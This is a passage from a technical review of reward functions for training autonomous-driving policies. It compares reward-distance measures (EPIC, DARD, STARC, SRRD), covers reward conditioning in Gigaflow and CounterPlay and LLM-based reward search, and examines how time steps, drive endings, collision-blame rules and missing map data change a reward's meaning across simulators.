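
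Skalse's group proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that some choice of policies would cause substantial regret. The upper limit on regret applies to any two policies, not only the best ones, which is useful in driving because training often stops short of the best policy. However, the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously.

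EPIC's guarantee is weaker because it compares regret with the size of the reward, while Skalse and colleagues compare it with the gap between the best and worst policies, which is the most that the choice of policy can change. An invented example shows how much this can matter. One reward function gives 1 for arriving in "moving", another subtracts 1 for it, and both subtract 100 whenever it rains. Suppose the car is moving in half the sampled steps and, independently, it rains in half of them. The rain penalty dominates both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01. But the car cannot influence the weather, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, and a STARC distance between them would be at its maximum.

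Skalse's group also found that impossible steps can still affect DARD through its final term. In their counterexample, an environment moves through three states in a fixed loop, and two reward functions give zero reward for every step in that loop. The functions differ only on steps that cannot occur, yet the DARD distance between them is above zero. The researchers also note that nobody had proved a limit on regret for DARD.

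They tested 223 ways of measuring the difference between reward functions. To do this, they generated many small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions, and computed the regret for 49,152 pairs of reward functions.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, measuring size and distance as EPIC does | 0.856 |
| STARC, adding up absolute values instead | 0.873 |

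STARC did best, but the details matter. Combining EPIC's canonical form with an unsuitable measure of size and distance lowered the correlation to 0.052.

Estimating a STARC distance is harder in a larger environment. For the robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The real distance is zero, but their estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a somewhat different reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so the order was right. Someone who computed only the 0.90 estimate would have concluded that two equivalent rewards were quite different. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflates the estimates because the calculation adds absolute values, so errors cannot cancel.

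### The distance depends on the data

All these distances depend on which steps the researcher samples, which is a serious problem for driving because events such as crashes are rare. Suppose one reward gives 1 for arriving in "moving", 0 for "stopped" and −1 for "crashed". Another is identical except that it gives −100 for a crash. When a reward depends only on the state the car arrives in, EPIC's canonical form just subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification to evaluate rewards based on images. For the two driving rewards, it means the EPIC distance can be calculated from the share of steps that end in a crash. The table assumes that the other steps are split equally between "moving" and "stopped".

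| Share of sampled steps ending in a crash | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.39 |

Every row compares the same two rewards. At ten steps a second, one crash per million steps is about one every 28 hours of driving, so data from a competent driver would make the rewards look almost equivalent. Data from a very bad driver brings the distance down again, because the crash penalty then dominates both rewards.

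Wulfe and colleagues warn of a related problem with DARD. A learned model of traffic may never predict a collision, because collisions are rare in its training data. If the sampled driving contains no collisions either, DARD can treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in their collision penalty.

Gleave's group built a reward called Mirage to test this weakness. It matches the true reward in the wall task, except that it gives even more reward near a false goal that is hard to reach. On data from random actions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. On data from an expert, it was 0.00005. Yet training with Mirage produced a policy that scored −30.4, about as bad as the policy from the worst learned reward. Mixing the two kinds of data raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture included the area near the false goal more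 often. A designer of a driving reward could similarly mix data from good driving and deliberately bad driving, but would still have to guess which mistakes to include.

Missing transitions also disrupt the canonical form. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a start and an end, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a test with eight states, they applied random shaping 1,000 times to the same reward. With every transition available, EPIC removed the shaping completely. For one transition with an underlying reward of 1, the canonical value varied with a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

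Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to the canonical form and relies more on steps that appear in the data. The researchers used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from, with seven kinds of data and four kinds of reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24.

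Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test STARC, but they object that estimating the expected return $V$, which is done iteratively, can take about as much computation as training a policy. That would defeat the purpose of comparing rewards directly. Skalse's group says STARC takes little computation. For a complex driving simulator, the amount probably falls between these two estimates. Researchers could use the same recorded drives for every reward and would not have to search for a good policy, but they would still need to estimate $V$ separately for each reward.

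### Using a distance on driving rewards

None of the papers that introduced EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD tests its distance on a driving simulator. Wulfe and colleagues suggest two uses that would suit autonomous driving. Experts could score a small set of drives by hand and train a benchmark reward on those scores, and researchers could then look for the learning method whose reward is closest to the benchmark. A company could also compare a retrained reward with the one already in use, and inspect the steps where they differ most before deploying the new one. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) instead uses EPIC during training, to control how far apart several learned rewards are.

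EPIC can miss differences between hand-written driving rewards because drives can end early. It ignores a constant bonus at every step, which is correct only if driving continues forever. For example, in the nuPlan version of the CaRL reward, described earlier, Jaeger and colleagues only rescaled the route reward and added a constant for each step survived, apart from any penalty for a crash. The EPIC distance between the original and nuPlan rewards would therefore be zero if computed only on steps before the end of a drive, although the two rewards encourage different driving. To detect the difference, the data would have to include the time after a crash, when the car earns nothing under either reward.

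A distance also does not show which of two rewards is better. The EPIC distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so the researcher needs a trusted reward to compare both with. Driving has no such agreed reward. Without one, Gleave's group suggests looking for clusters of similar rewards, since several methods that arrive at the same reward are more likely to be right. That may work for rewards learned independently, but hand-written driving rewards can share the same mistake. All nine that Knox's group tested tolerated far too many crashes.

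The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of drives, so the ranking serves as the reference. Muslimani and colleagues note that it can also compare two reward functions with each other, but then it has the same limitation as the other distances.

Even similarity to a successful reward may be a poor guide to how well a new reward will work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They measured how closely each one correlated with the reward that experts had designed for GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. This similarity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in finishing position (correlation −0.177, where a lower position number is better). In three of ten full runs of the method, the final agent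 finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

This is limited evidence against EPIC or STARC. Ma and colleagues used plain correlation without removing shaping, so two equivalent rewards could have looked different. They also measured finishing positions after 300 rounds of training instead of the full 1,500, and some agents might have improved later.

Finally, reward distances don't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. In the bouncing-balls experiment, the distance between the true reward and its shaped version is zero, but training with the shaped version raised the return from 9.6 to 12.0. Wulfe and colleagues also trained policies for the robot arm with 128 randomly weighted rewards. Policies trained with rewards at a small DARD distance from the true one generally had high returns, but some did badly because their rewards gave almost nothing until the arm reached its target. Earlier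 experiments suggested that those policies would have succeeded with more training. Likewise, the distance between the Roach and CaRL rewards on a given set of drives does not depend on the mini-batch size, although the mini-batch size determined which reward trained the better car.

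## Can many reward functions be tried in one go?

Training a separate car for every reward function is expensive, and a reward distance cannot show how a car will actually drive. Reward conditioning is another way to try many rewards. Researchers train a single policy under many different reward weights, give it the weights as an input, and later change how it drives by changing that input. The method has five steps:

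1. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws a random set of weights for every car.
2. At each step, it computes each car's reward with that car's own weights.
3. The network receives the car's weights along with its usual observation.
4. The learning algorithm updates one shared network with the experience of all the cars.
5. After training, the researchers choose a set of weights, hold it fixed, and let the policy drive.

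The third step is essential. Let $G_k(\pi)$ be the average discounted total of reward term $k$, before weighting, when a car follows policy $\pi$. If the weights $w_k$ vary at random and the network cannot see them, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\sum_k w_k\,G_k(\pi)\right] = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,G_k(\pi)$$

where $\bar{w}_k$ is the average of $w_k$. This is the same as training on the average weights. A network that sees the weights can follow a different policy $\pi_w$ for each set, so training maximizes the average of $\sum_k w_k\,G_k(\pi_w)$ instead.

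In the earlier example with a fast and a cautious policy, the best choice switches from fast to cautious at a crash penalty of about 2,222. If the penalty varies evenly between 0 and 5,000, its average is 2,500, so a network that doesn't receive the penalty as an input should always drive cautiously. With that input, it should drive fast whenever the penalty is below 2,222.

### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied reward conditioning on a very large scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each, and one network controls them all. The nine-term PufferDrive reward described earlier is a fixed version of Gigaflow's reward, which has a tenth term for crossing the stop line at a red light. In Gigaflow, reaching a goal or waypoint always earns 1, and the small terms for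 speed and time also stay fixed. The other settings vary from car to car:

| Setting | Range in training | Value for safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 per m/s | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Off-road penalty | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for each broken comfort limit | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Heading weight | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
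| Extra penalty for speed against the lane direction | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Lane-centre weight | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00375 |
| Preferred offset from the lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0 |
| Reversing penalty | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Red-light penalty | 0 to 1 | 1 |

A car randomly assigned a collision penalty of 0.2 loses 1.2 for a crash at 10 m/s, little more than it earns at one waypoint, while a car assigned 2.8 loses 3.8 for the same crash. The paper reports 12 conditioned parameters, but its table gives random ranges for only these ten. It also describes a penalty for running stop signs in one passage but mentions only red lights in another. Sisask and colleagues, who adapted the method for Tartu, were unsure how the original stop-line term worked.

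Each car sees its own reward weights but not the other cars' weights or goals, so it has to cope with drivers who may be careful or reckless. Cusumano-Towner's team also added faulty drivers. Up to 5% of cars occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

The team also limited red lights in training to ten seconds, because discounting makes the cars more likely to run long ones. Gigaflow uses a discount factor of 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds. If a goal lies just beyond the light, the car loses about 0.03 of the reward for reaching it by waiting ten seconds, and about 0.18 by waiting a minute. If we ignore the risk of a crash, a car with a red-light penalty of 0.1 would therefore stop for the short light and run the long one.

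A full Gigaflow training run takes a trillion steps and covers 1.6 billion km. It needs about 1,900 GPU-hours, or just under ten days on eight A100 GPUs. That is about 40% more GPU time than the final CaRL policy for CARLA used, but the run has more than 3,000 times as many steps. Gigaflow gets some of its speed by discarding routine driving steps, where the difference between the actual and the expected outcome is less than 1% of the largest recent differences, because PPO would learn little from them. This removes about 80% of the steps and makes training 2.3 times as fast.

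When every car was given the safe values in the table, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in Gigaflow. The same policy beat the best earlier results on benchmarks in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Other driving projects have since adopted the method, including *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *TerraTransfer* (2026).

Cusumano-Towner's team drove 200 random combinations of settings through scenes from nuPlan to find out which settings change the driving most. They grouped the resulting paths and measured how much information each setting gave about a path's group. The preferred offset from the lane centre gave the most, followed by the goal distance, the lane-centre weight and the comfort penalty. The first two change what a reward term measures rather than how heavily it counts. For example, a car that has to pass close to its goal will change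 lanes to do so.

The collision penalty is not among the top six, but it may still have an effect. The analysis is based on paths, and a setting that prevents a rare crash would hardly change the typical path.

### Three driving styles from one network

A conditioned policy is useful for comparing rewards only if it responds to the weights as intended. Distelzweig and colleagues checked this on BehaviorBench, their benchmark in PufferDrive. They trained a conditioned policy for 100 billion steps, which took about 160 GPU-hours, and defined three driving styles:

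| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed at which reaching the goal counts | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 per m/s | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Off-road penalty | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for each broken comfort limit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Heading weight | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Lane-centre weight | 0.00025 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 |
| Preferred offset from the lane centre | 0 | 0 | 0.5 m |

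Each style then controlled one car in 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles, while IDM controlled the surrounding traffic. As intended, the aggressive style was the least comfortable and reached its goal most often, and the cautious style reached its goal least often. Part of the difference in reaching goals probably comes from the first row of the table, because slowing to 5 m/s takes time and the drives are short.

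The aggressive style also collided most, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig's group suggests that hesitating in dense traffic can cause dangerous situations. Another possible explanation is that the cautious reward penalizes emergency braking more than the normal reward does, but penalizes collisions equally. Braking harder than 3 m/s² for two seconds breaks one comfort limit for 20 steps, which adds a penalty of 2 under the cautious weights and 1 under the normal ones. A crash at 10 m/s adds a penalty of 4 under both.

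The researchers saw a similar problem when each style controlled every car that the policy could drive. They used a realism score that falls when simulated cars collide more often than real ones did. For collisions in the interactive scenes, the normal style scored 0.919, the aggressive style 0.878 and the cautious style 0.854. They also found individual oddities, such as a normal car that failed to complete a left turn and an aggressive car that drove in the wrong lane. A label such as "cautious" therefore describes the designer's intent, and only a test can show how the weights behind it affect safety.

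### Retrying failed drives in another style

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the range of styles to improve a policy that has stopped learning. It starts from a policy trained with Distelzweig's method and set to the normal style. This policy runs out of time in 23% of its test drives in the interactive scenes, often because it keeps waiting for a gap in the traffic.

When a car fails in training, the method goes back to an earlier moment when the network still predicted a fairly high return. The car tries again from there under five sets of weights, one for each of the three styles and one for each midpoint between neighbouring styles. Wei's team accepts a retry only if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road and causes no new or earlier accident for anyone else. The retry must also succeed a second time with new random draws. The network then learns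 to imitate the successful drive with the normal weights as input.

The next table gives scores on the interactive scenes, averaged over eight kinds of traffic. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping. Every row except the first adds a billion training steps.

| Further training | Score at the normal setting |
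|---|---|
| None | 58.5 |
| More self-play | 58.7 |
| Retries without a change of style | 59.8 |
| Retries in the aggressive style only | 65.8 |
| Retries in all five styles | 66.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the aggressive retries, which is consistent with a policy that fails mainly by waiting too long. Adding the other styles raised the score by less than a point but reduced at-fault collisions from 3.06% to 2.57% of drives. All the results depend on one starting policy, although Wei's team repeated the further training with three seeds.

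The researchers chose among retries by outcome because each style has its own reward scale. When they instead picked the retry with the highest return under its own weights, the score fell from 66.6 to 63.4.

Wei's team also tested the starting policy at other settings without further training. Moving from the normal to the aggressive style raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9, a larger gain than CounterPlay achieved at the normal setting. At-fault collisions rose only from 3.75% to 4.38% of drives. The goal conditions were the same for both styles, so the change in driving accounts for the difference. A designer with a conditioned policy can find such an improvement in a few hours of testing at most, whereas separate training would require a new run for every set of weights.

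### Does this replace separate training?

Conditioning covers only the terms that the researchers included in training, which is one obstacle to training a single policy, testing hundreds of sets of weights, and keeping the best. Setting a weight to zero switches a term off, but no weight can add a new term. V-Max's three rewards would fit into one conditioned policy, because the safety and navigation rewards are the behaviour reward with some weights set to zero. The Roach and CaRL rewards would not, because no choice of weights turns Roach's sum into CaRL's product.

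Even for rewards that fit, the network may not learn the best driving for a given set of weights, because it has to learn every style and training improves its average performance across all of them. Distelzweig's conditioned network has 635,000 parameters, only 3% more than the version for a single reward, and both trained for the same number of steps. All styles also share one set of hyperparameters, although different rewards can need different ones, as the mini-batch experiment with Roach and CaRL showed.

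Settings near a flip point are especially likely to mislead. In the example above, the network should switch from fast to cautious driving at a penalty of 2,222. If it switched at 2,600 instead, its average return would fall by only about 0.13 points out of roughly 80, so training would do little to correct the error. But a designer who tested the network at a penalty of 2,500 would see the fast policy, which crashes ten times as often as the cautious one, even though the cautious policy earns a higher return at that penalty.

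CounterPlay provides some evidence that this kind of error happens in practice. Under the normal weights, reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each broken comfort limit subtracts 0.05. Ignoring the smaller terms, a retry that reached its goal with fewer than 20 violations would have earned more under those weights than the drive that timed out. If many of the accepted retries were that smooth, the starting policy had failed to find the best driving for its own reward, even after 100 billion steps. Wei and colleagues don't report the retries' returns under the normal weights, so the evidence is only suggestive.

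Self-play adds another complication because the other cars' weights affect the traffic. A conditioned car with cautious weights learns among drivers of every style. If researchers trained a separate policy with only the cautious weights, all the other cars would be cautious too. Traffic style can have a large effect, as in CounterPlay, where the starting policy at the normal setting scored 68.5 in aggressive traffic and 49.4 in cautious traffic. The two methods could therefore produce different drivers from the same weights even if both learned perfectly.

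The designer also has to choose the ranges from which training draws the weights. Changing these ranges alters both the traffic and how much practice the network gets with each style. Distelzweig's group points out that much of the effort saved on designing a reward goes into choosing the ranges.

To test this directly, researchers could choose perhaps five sets of weights and train five separate policies on each set, using different seeds, plus five conditioned policies. The same frozen mixture of drivers would control the other cars in every run, so that only the training method differed. For each set of weights, the researchers could compare the returns of the conditioned and separate policies, because both would use the same reward. They could then score all the cars with a separate metric and check whether both methods put the five sets in the same order. At 160 GPU-hours each, the 30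 runs would take about 4,800 GPU-hours if the conditioned policies trained for as long as the separate ones. Giving the conditioned policies more training would also be worthwhile, since each has five or more styles to learn.

*SPACeR* (2025) trained 22 separate self-play policies, each for a billion steps, with different weights for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Some even earned a small reward for colliding. A conditioned policy that takes the same three weights as inputs could be compared directly with these 22. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies with and without conditioning, but the fixed rewards match none of their three styles, so their results do not isolate the effect of conditioning.

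### Letting a language model search for rewards

Unlike conditioning, automated search can produce new reward terms, but it needs a separate training run for each candidate reward function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) compares two such search methods on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, flying a quadcopter and opening a cabinet.

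Both follow the loop described earlier, in which a language model writes reward functions, a program trains policies with them, and the model revises the code. The older method, Eureka, gives the model the simulator's source code and scores the policies with a human-written metric. After each round, the model receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each term changed during training. In this comparison, the loop ran for five rounds, with eight reward functions in each.

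Cardenoso and Caarls' own method, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the task and needs neither the source code nor a ready-made metric. The language model also writes three evaluation programs, each with its own measure of success, which vote on the best candidate in every round.

The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on every task, then trained policies with the ten final rewards using four new seeds. For both methods, the final rewards did worse on average than the simulator's original reward on all five tasks. The best of the ten LEARN-Opt rewards beat the original on three tasks. On the cabinet task, it was clearly better than Eureka's best, which failed almost completely. Neither method consistently beat the original reward on the hardest task, which was to make a humanoid robot run.

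Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a designer should run the search several times and keep the best result. Their best-of-ten scores are probably too high, however, because they picked each winner using the same four seeds on which they report its score. The original reward did not benefit from this selection effect, described earlier. Cardenoso and Caarls also used hand-written metrics to pick the winners, and a designer without such a metric would have to rely on LEARN-Opt's own evaluation programs, which could give a worse result.

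The experiments used gpt-4.1-nano, a small language model from 2025, so the stronger models of 2026 may produce fewer bad rewards. But results also varied between runs in the Gran Turismo 7 work by Ma's group, described earlier.

Repeated searches would take a lot of compute for driving. Five rounds of eight candidates require 40 training runs. At 12 to 48 GPU-hours per run, the range assumed earlier for V-Max, one search would take 480 to 1,920 GPU-hours and ten searches would take 4,800 to 19,200. Conditioning could reduce the compute needed if the language model proposed only the terms and each training run covered a range of weights for them. The search would then no longer reject a useful term just because its first weight was wrong, although a conditioned policy might need a longer run to learn all the resulting styles well.

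## Why does the same reward mean something different in another simulator?

A reward term combines a rule, such as "subtract 1 for running a red light", with the simulator code that detects when a car has run one. Researchers who move a formula to another simulator keep the rule but replace the detection code, so the same drive may earn a different reward. The same weights can also have a different effect, because many terms apply once per step and simulators differ in the length of a step.

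### The time step

Suppose a reward function subtracts 0.01 for every step in which the car is moving and adds 10 when it arrives. Over a 20-second drive, the penalties total 2 in a simulator that runs at 10 steps a second and 4 in one that runs at 20. The same discount factor also covers a different length of time. As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, which last 10 seconds in the first simulator and 5 in the second.

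Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the correction:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r\,\delta t, \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma^{\delta t}$$

Here $\delta t$ is the new step length as a fraction of the old one, in this case one half. The table applies it to the example.

| | 10 steps a second | 20 steps, uncorrected | 20 steps, corrected |
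|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Total penalty before discounting | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Looks ahead about | 10 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Arrival reward after discounting | 1.35 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| Penalties after discounting | −0.87 | −0.98 | −0.86 |
| Return | 0.49 | −0.80 | 0.48 |

Raising the simulator's rate from ten to 20 steps a second changes the best policy from driving to staying parked, unless the designer corrects the numbers for the new rate. At 20 steps a second, driving earns less than the zero a parked car earns, mostly because the discount factor shrinks the arrival reward by a factor of more than seven.

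The arrival reward stays at 10 in every column, because a car arrives once however finely the simulator divides the drive. *ACERAC* (2021) tests learning algorithms with steps 3 and 10 times finer than usual, and divides the rewards by 3 and 10 while raising the discount factor to $0.99^{1/3}$ and $0.99^{1/10}$. This scaling works for rewards that accrue at every step, but dividing a collision penalty the same way would make a crash count for less relative to everything else.

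Driving rewards often mix the two kinds. The nine-term PufferDrive reward described earlier multiplies its heading, lane, speed, reversing and time terms by the step length, but not its comfort penalty. Two seconds of hard braking would therefore subtract 1 from the total reward at 10 steps a second and 2 at 20. V-Max's navigation reward adds 0.2 for any step in which the car makes progress, however little, so the total bonus would also double. CaRL's progress term needs no correction, because a car covers half as much of the route in a step half as long.

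Even a corrected formula can be harder to learn from when steps are shorter. Tallec and colleagues proved that shortening the step reduces the effect of any one action on the return, so an algorithm that compares estimated returns for different actions has to detect smaller differences. Two such algorithms failed in their experiments when the steps were very short. SAC also relies on such estimates, so it may have the same weakness.

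*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) identifies a smaller remaining discrepancy. The usual return gives the first reward full weight, although that reward arrives one step later. With steps of equal length, correcting this multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The discrepancy matters only when the step length varies, as it might in a real car with irregular computing delays.

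Jaeger and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested CaRL. They had trained the policy at ten steps a second, but CARLA's benchmark runs at 20, so they had it repeat each action once. The policy still made ten decisions a second, as in training.

### When a drive ends

A CARLA benchmark route is one to three kilometres long and takes several minutes. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan and Waymax drives last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres. CaRL's reward gives 100 points for completing a route of any length, so each metre earns 0.1 points on a 1 km route and at least 1 point on these short drives. The 1-point collision penalty therefore cancels out ten metres of progress on the 1 km route, but a metre or less on the short drives.

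A nuPlan drive also runs for its full 15 seconds after the car has finished its route, which is why Jaeger and colleagues added the survival bonus mentioned earlier. The general formula is

$$r^*_t = (1 - s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

Here $r_t$ is the original reward, $N$ is the number of steps in the drive (150) and $s$ is the share of the points that the car earns by surviving (0.6). Suppose a car finishes its route after ten seconds. Under the original reward, a crash in the last five seconds would lose it only 1 point, the crash penalty. With the bonus, it would also lose 0.4 points for each of the 50 remaining steps, or 20 points in total. Because the formula divides by $N$, the total bonus would be the same at any step length.

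Other parts of the reward changed as well:

| | CARLA | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Running a red light or stop sign | Ends the drive | No effect |
| Straying 30 m from the route, or standing still for 90 seconds | Ends the drive | No effect |
| Another road user hits the stationary car | Ends the drive | No effect |
| Distance from the lane centre | Any distance reduces the reward | The first 0.5 m is free |
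| Penalty for discomfort or a projected collision | Lasts 500 steps | Lasts until the end of the drive |
| Braking that counts as uncomfortable | Above 20 m/s² | Above 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration that counts as uncomfortable | Above 9 m/s² | Above 4.89 m/s² |

Some of these changes follow from the length of the drive, since a car can't stand still for 90 seconds in a 15-second simulation. Others follow from the nuPlan recordings, in which human drivers are regularly recorded crossing red lights and stop signs, partly because the labels are wrong, and leave the lane centre to pass parked cars. Jaeger's group says the method needed only minimal adaptation, which is fair for the learning algorithm, but an emergency stop at 8 m/s² counts as comfortable under one version of the reward and uncomfortable under the other.

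### Red lights in Tartu and in CARLA

Sisask and colleagues want to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a map of the city and used CARLA only for testing. Their two policies had not been trained with CARLA's maps, traffic or infraction checks. On the test routes of an older CARLA benchmark, both got Driving Scores of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. One of them, a transformer, completed 84% of its route distance on average, so it lost most of its points through infractions.

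In the researchers' version of PufferDrive, a car gets the red-light penalty only if it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The researchers reviewed 110 of the transformer's red-light violations, and in about 84% of them the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red.

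Suppose a car 4.5 metres long crosses the line on yellow, and the junction begins ten metres further on. If the light turns red when the front of the car is six metres past the line, CARLA records a violation, but the training reward subtracts nothing, so the policy was not trained to avoid this.

Sisask's group offers the mismatch as a hypothesis and did not retrain with CARLA's definition to confirm it. Gigaflow's result is hard to explain this way. As far as the group knows, Gigaflow's model of traffic lights and its penalty for running them are similar to the group's own, yet it committed very few red-light violations in CARLA. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, which may have helped, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

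The other 16% of the violations exploited the loophole mentioned earlier. The stop line crosses only the lane that enters the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and avoided the penalty. A rough calculation shows why this could earn more reward than waiting. In the test settings, the penalty for touching the stop line at a red light is 1. The penalty for driving against the direction of the lane is about 0.025 per step, so a one-second detour loses about 0.25, the reward for one waypoint. Waypoints are on average five seconds apart, so waiting ten seconds at the light delays about two of them.

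The detour is a fault under any rule, though the late crossings might be acceptable under a different one. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would apply in any lane.

The Tartu map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same lines, so it lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Most of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed in CARLA were harmless, because the car had nobody to yield to or stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

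To test what the policy had learned about these lines, the team staged 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other, as the reward encouraged. They apparently ignored the stop lines, which had no effect on the reward.

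The car treated pedestrians similarly. When one was walking over a crosswalk, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Most of this behavior would not show up in a test that counted only collisions.

CARLA also penalizes leaving the planned route, which the training reward did not. In training, a Tartu car that took a wrong turn could still drive to its next waypoint. The policies left the planned route in 45% of the test drives. This often seems to have happened because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the waypoint.

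### Who is to blame for a collision?

When another car runs a red light and hits CaRL from behind, CARLA counts the collision as CaRL's fault, but nuPlan normally would not. According to Charraut and colleagues, a car in nuPlan is not at fault for a collision with its rear bumper, and never at fault if it is standing still. It is at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle or is occupying more than one lane.

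V-Max reports both total collisions and at-fault collisions for the same drives. Its best policy trained with SAC collided in 1.74% of drives and was at fault in 1.17%. The rule-based planner by Dauner's group collided in 4.70% and was at fault in 1.11%. The trained policy looks far safer than the planner if every collision counts, but only about as safe if just at-fault collisions count.

How a reward function penalizes collisions also affects what the car learns. If it penalizes every collision equally, a car in log replay has an incentive to keep up with the traffic behind it. If it doesn't penalize rear-end collisions, sudden braking is less likely to lead to a penalty. CaRL's nuPlan reward is between the two, since it ignores a collision only when the car is moving at less than 0.05 m/s.

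The simulator itself causes some collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions that their Gigaflow policy had in 44,097 Waymax drives. Other vehicles caused 55.6% of them, for example by swerving into the car, and another 41.7% had already begun when the drive started. Only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, nine of the policy's 15 collisions came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise. For a policy this good, a collision penalty in Waymax would be almost entirely noise.

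Waymax's reacting vehicles cause some of this trouble. They follow their recorded paths and adjust only their speed, and when a path runs out they continue in a straight line, even if the road curves. Parked vehicles start at the end of their paths, so they drive off in a straight line too. Charraut's team considered this too unrealistic and tested its policies in log replay instead.

### Data that the simulator lacks

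A speeding penalty requires a speed limit, and the Waymo recordings contain none, so Charraut and colleagues inferred the limits. They assumed 70 mph on highways. Elsewhere, they used the lowest limit that the human driver did not exceed, choosing from the 25, 35 and 45 mph limits that apply in the two cities where Waymo recorded.

With this method, a road with a real limit of 45 mph gets an estimated limit of 25 mph if the human driver was stuck in slow traffic. If V-Max's behaviour reward uses the same estimates, a car that legally drives at 40 mph there loses 0.6 at every step. A human who speeds at 40 mph in a 35 mph zone raises the estimated limit to 45 mph. The human drivers' compliance score of 99.97% is therefore weak evidence of how lawfully they drove, because their own speeds determined the limits.

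CARLA has speed signs, but the limit in CaRL's reward starts at 30 km/h and changes only when the car passes one. Until then, a car driving at 50 km/h on a road where that is allowed earns nothing for its progress.

The comfort measure needed more changes. Charraut's team first used nuPlan's limits on acceleration, turning and jerk, but only 40% of the human drives in the Waymo data met them. The team traced the problem to unrealistic values for the overall size of the jerk. With that part of the test removed, 82% passed. Nearly all human drives should pass, so the team says the measure still needs work.

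By contrast, Jaeger and colleagues report that 99% of human drives in nuPlan's own recordings pass nuPlan's comfort test. People in the Waymo recordings probably did not drive that much more roughly. Noise is a more likely cause, because calculating jerk from recorded speeds magnifies small errors. At ten steps a second, an error of 0.05 m/s in a single speed reading produces a false jerk of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.1^2} = 10\ \text{m/s}^3$$

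The limit is 8.37, so one bad reading could fail a smooth drive, and a comfort reward based on the same calculation would partly reward clean data. V-Max's comfort percentages, given earlier, are therefore not comparable with nuPlan's comfort scores.

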